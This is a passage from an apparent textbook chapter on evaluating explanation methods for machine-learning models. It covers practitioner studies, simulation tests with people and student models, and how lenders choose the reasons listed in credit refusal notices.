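If φ ignores a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whether g is trained or random, so its correct attribution is zero in both cases. In networks with residual connections, information can bypass a randomized layer, so the output may not change much. For ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that class scores before and after randomization were still clearly correlated.

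The argument about φ doesn't apply once the lower layers are random too, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then. Its failure therefore needs another explanation, such as Yona and Greenfeld's point about images with a single object. Binder and colleagues make a stronger case against using the size of the change as a score, which Adebayo and colleagues didn't propose. They described the tests as checks to run before using a method, and a method that passes could still highlight the wrong features.

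## Studies of how explanations are used

Data scientists who explain a real model seldom have a known correct answer to check an explanation against. To find out what they do when two methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them. All worked for American technology or finance companies and used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

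These disagreements can affect whether people trust a model. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely, and in the other it made refusal less likely. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for why a neural network had rated a criminal defendant as likely to reoffend. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

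Participants who saw a disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and input × gradient only 7% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data (23%).

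Of these reasons, only intuition had much to do with the explanations shown, and intuition can mislead. One participant noticed that input × gradient gave weight only to age and race and thought this might indicate biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible could have missed this possible bias.

Participants had little other information, however. They saw two bar charts and couldn't run the model, so they couldn't test either explanation. They also weren't told what the explanation was for. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends", and one participant explained that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the defendant with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour close to this input. That is a better answer than naming a favourite method, since gradients and Shapley values measure different things.

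People can run further tests at work, but few participants said they did. Of the 19 who described their own practice, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of these relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreement, and two used some measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution at all, but that is 12 of 14 people. They also count a preference for well-founded theory as arbitrary, which seems harsh.

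### Words that people marked

Researchers can make intuitive judgments of explanations more systematic by asking people to mark the words that support an answer, then measuring how closely an attribution matches those words. This measures plausibility, as does the human review that Neely and colleagues later suggested.

Suppose a review calls a film dull and badly acted and ends with "3 out of 10". People mark "dull" and "badly acted", but the classifier uses only the rating, as BERT models trained on IMDB reviews tend to do. An attribution that highlights the rating is correct about the model but matches none of the marked words. A program that highlights every word found in a dictionary of insults would match the marked words well without using the model.

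Annotators can also leave out words that people would accept as evidence. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, show a film review in which the annotator marked "this is one to see" but not the nearby words "enjoyable movie". A model could reasonably use either phrase, but an attribution that highlighted "enjoyable" would lose points.

The words people mark in a text help to explain their decisions about it. Pruthi and colleagues trained a BERT model on 600 film reviews to predict the labels that people had given. It was right 75.5% of the time. When they also trained it to attend to the words people had marked, its accuracy rose to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as they removed more of the marks at random.

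Comparing an attribution with human marks is also useful once other tests have shown that the attribution is faithful. A poor match then suggests that the model relies on different evidence from people, which a hospital or a court would want to know. Without those tests, a poor match could instead mean that the attribution is wrong.

### Simulation tests with people

Other studies test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran two such *simulation tests* with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

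In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

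Hase and Bansal made sure that the model was wrong on half the inputs, so a student who simply gave the right answer would score 50%. They tested LIME and four other methods:

- *Anchor* finds words or values that nearly guarantee the prediction while they are present.
- *Prototype* shows the most similar case the model has learned, along with the features that make it similar.
- *Decision boundary* shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction.
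- The *composite* combines all of these.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell once students had the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
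| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's result on incomes and Prototype's result on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, one would expect about one such result by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. It also had no group that saw the examples a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

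Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, where it raised accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students did better after explanations they rated highly, which is another reason not to choose explanations by asking people which they like.

An accurate explanation can also fail to help people predict a model's output. One model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but its prediction became negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given the three original words very small weights, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same. Only 7 of 13 responses predicted the new output correctly, about as many as by guessing. LIME estimates the effect of deleting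 a word, and "devoid" may have had its own effect, which scores for the original words could not show.

Because the study left out attention, gradients and Shapley values, it can't settle which of those is most useful.

### Simulation tests with a second model

Pruthi and colleagues replaced the people with *student* models, which can learn from thousands of examples. The model to be explained, called the *teacher*, was a BERT classifier that judged IMDB reviews correctly 93.5% of the time. Students learned from the teacher's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its output for new reviews without any explanations. The value of an explanation method is

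accuracy of students trained with explanations − accuracy of students trained without them

where accuracy is the share of new reviews on which student and teacher agree. Each method highlighted the 10% of tokens it scored highest.

Students used the highlights in one of two ways. In *attention regularization*, the training loss included a term proportional to KL(α_explanation ‖ α_student), which penalised the student for attending to tokens that were not highlighted. Here α_explanation spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted tokens. In *multitask learning*, the student predicted both the teacher's answer and which tokens the method would highlight.

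Pruthi and colleagues also tried random highlights and a trivial code that marked the label by position, highlighting the start of a positive review and the stretch just after the start of a negative one. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT student and of a BiLSTM without attention, with the number of training reviews.

| Highlights | BERT, regularization, 1,000 | BERT, multitask, 8,000 | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 | BiLSTM, multitask, 8,000 |
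|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 94.9 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 94.5 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 93.8 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Gradient, length | 91.6 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 86.9 |
| Input × gradient | 91.7 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
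| Attention | 93.9 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention ranked first with every BERT student. With the BiLSTMs, it did about as well as Integrated Gradients and layer conductance (a similar calculation applied to a hidden layer). LIME and plain gradients usually helped little. The comparison did not include a Shapley method.

Attention has an obvious advantage when students learn by adjusting their own attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that it also did well in multitask learning, even with a student that had no attention. This is a good reply, but with 4,000 reviews, attention raised that student's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 4.7 for random highlights and 6.3 for the trivial code. Much of the gain therefore came from having a second task to learn, or another way of learning the label, rather than from knowing which words mattered to the teacher. The trivial code's gain also contradicts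 the claim that trivial explanations never beat having no explanation, at least for this student.

The results also differ from those of removal tests. On the same teacher, LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it was of little use to most students. Attention ranked second on comprehensiveness, whereas in ERASER it ranked behind both LIME and gradients.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on 30 people recruited online, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 more. Those who had seen random highlights averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the results do not show that random highlights are better, or that attention's advantage for student models carries over to people.

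### Random highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system is a useful check on these designs. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, yet it would score well on any test that measures only how well people do their jobs with an explanation.

A simulation test can have the same flaw if people see the explanation of the prediction they have to guess. Suppose someone can tell that a review is positive and sees that the highlighted words are only commas. They would conclude that the model was wrong and so predicted "negative". With two classes, this person could predict every output perfectly from random highlights.

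Hase and Bansal's designs avoid this problem. In the forward test, students see no explanations while predicting, and during the study phase they already know which of the model's answers were wrong. In the counterfactual test, they know whether the model was right about the original input, but this doesn't reveal what it will predict for the altered one. Pruthi and colleagues also withhold explanations from the final test. Their students never see the correct labels, so the invented system could give them a little information, because its commas would show which of the teacher's answers were mistakes. Random highlights without this code serve as a control.

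Another kind of unfaithful explanation could still help the student models. Someone who highlighted emotional words without looking at the teacher would help a student learn to judge film reviews, and a student that judged them perfectly would agree with the teacher 93.5% of the time. The best BERT student trained on attention reached 96.6%, so it must have copied nearly half of the teacher's mistakes. But the student without explanations reached 94.9% and must have copied at least a fifth of them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning about this teacher. Scoring students separately on the teacher's mistakes would help show this.

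Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test is therefore the strongest of these designs, because the explanation can't give away the answer and knowing the right label isn't enough to succeed. Like all simulation tests, though, it measures whether people can use an explanation, and they may fail to use even a perfectly accurate one.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A rejected loan applicant may want to know what the model would have decided if something in the application had been different, which is much the same question a student faces in the counterfactual test. American lenders don't have to answer that question directly, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to state the principal reasons for a refusal in an *adverse action notice*. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to examine how far a real setting can determine what counts as a faithful explanation.

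Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons listed in a notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related measures into factors that a notice can list, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

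Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to a test of the finished notice. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and the notice whose factors correlate most closely with falls in risk scores best. A notice chosen by the procedure can't score worse than another, so passing the test is no evidence that the bank chose the right reasons. The bank has to justify the choices behind both the procedure and the test, starting with what the law requires.

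The official interpretation of the rules requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which excludes reasons that merely sound convincing. It also seems to exclude conditional Shapley values, which can give credit to a feature the model never used. The bank's method gives such a feature zero credit.

The choice of reference profile is less clear-cut. Suppose predicted risk rises by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit that an applicant uses, and by 0.2 for each year missing from their credit history. The applicant uses 70% and has a three-year history:

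| Reference profile | Share due to credit use | Share due to short history |
|---|---|---|
| Barely qualifies: 40% used, 5 years | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Very strong: 20% used, 20 years | 2.5 | 3.4 |

When the applicant is compared with the very strong profile, a short credit history is the main reason for the refusal. But the bank approves people with only two more years of history, so high credit use better explains the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing applicants with a profile close to the approval line, partly for this reason and partly because a refusal notice should help the applicant qualify. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although its published example uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each measure.

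The legal text supports their choice of a reference near the approval line but does not require it. One of its two examples of acceptable methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other compares them with the average of all applicants. The argument for their choice therefore rests mainly on the purpose of the notice.

Neither the text nor the purpose of the rules settles how to treat factors that act together. In the earlier example, the Shapley value split the joint effect of credit history and credit use between them, so the notice named neither, although correcting either would have removed the whole effect. This counts against the bank's method if notices are meant to help people find errors and improve their applications. The method is easier to defend if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference,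 but the rules don't define the term that way or require lenders to state how much each factor contributed.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix that example. But if either of two bad factors was enough to cause the same penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, so the ranking would miss both, just as leave-one-out missed "excellent" and "superb". For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement.

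Lenders could treat the two factors as one combined reason, since correcting both removes the whole effect in either case. The bank's procedure already groups related measures, but credit history and credit use may be too different to combine in a notice. Even if the notice named both, the applicant wouldn't learn from it whether correcting one would be enough, and the rules don't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
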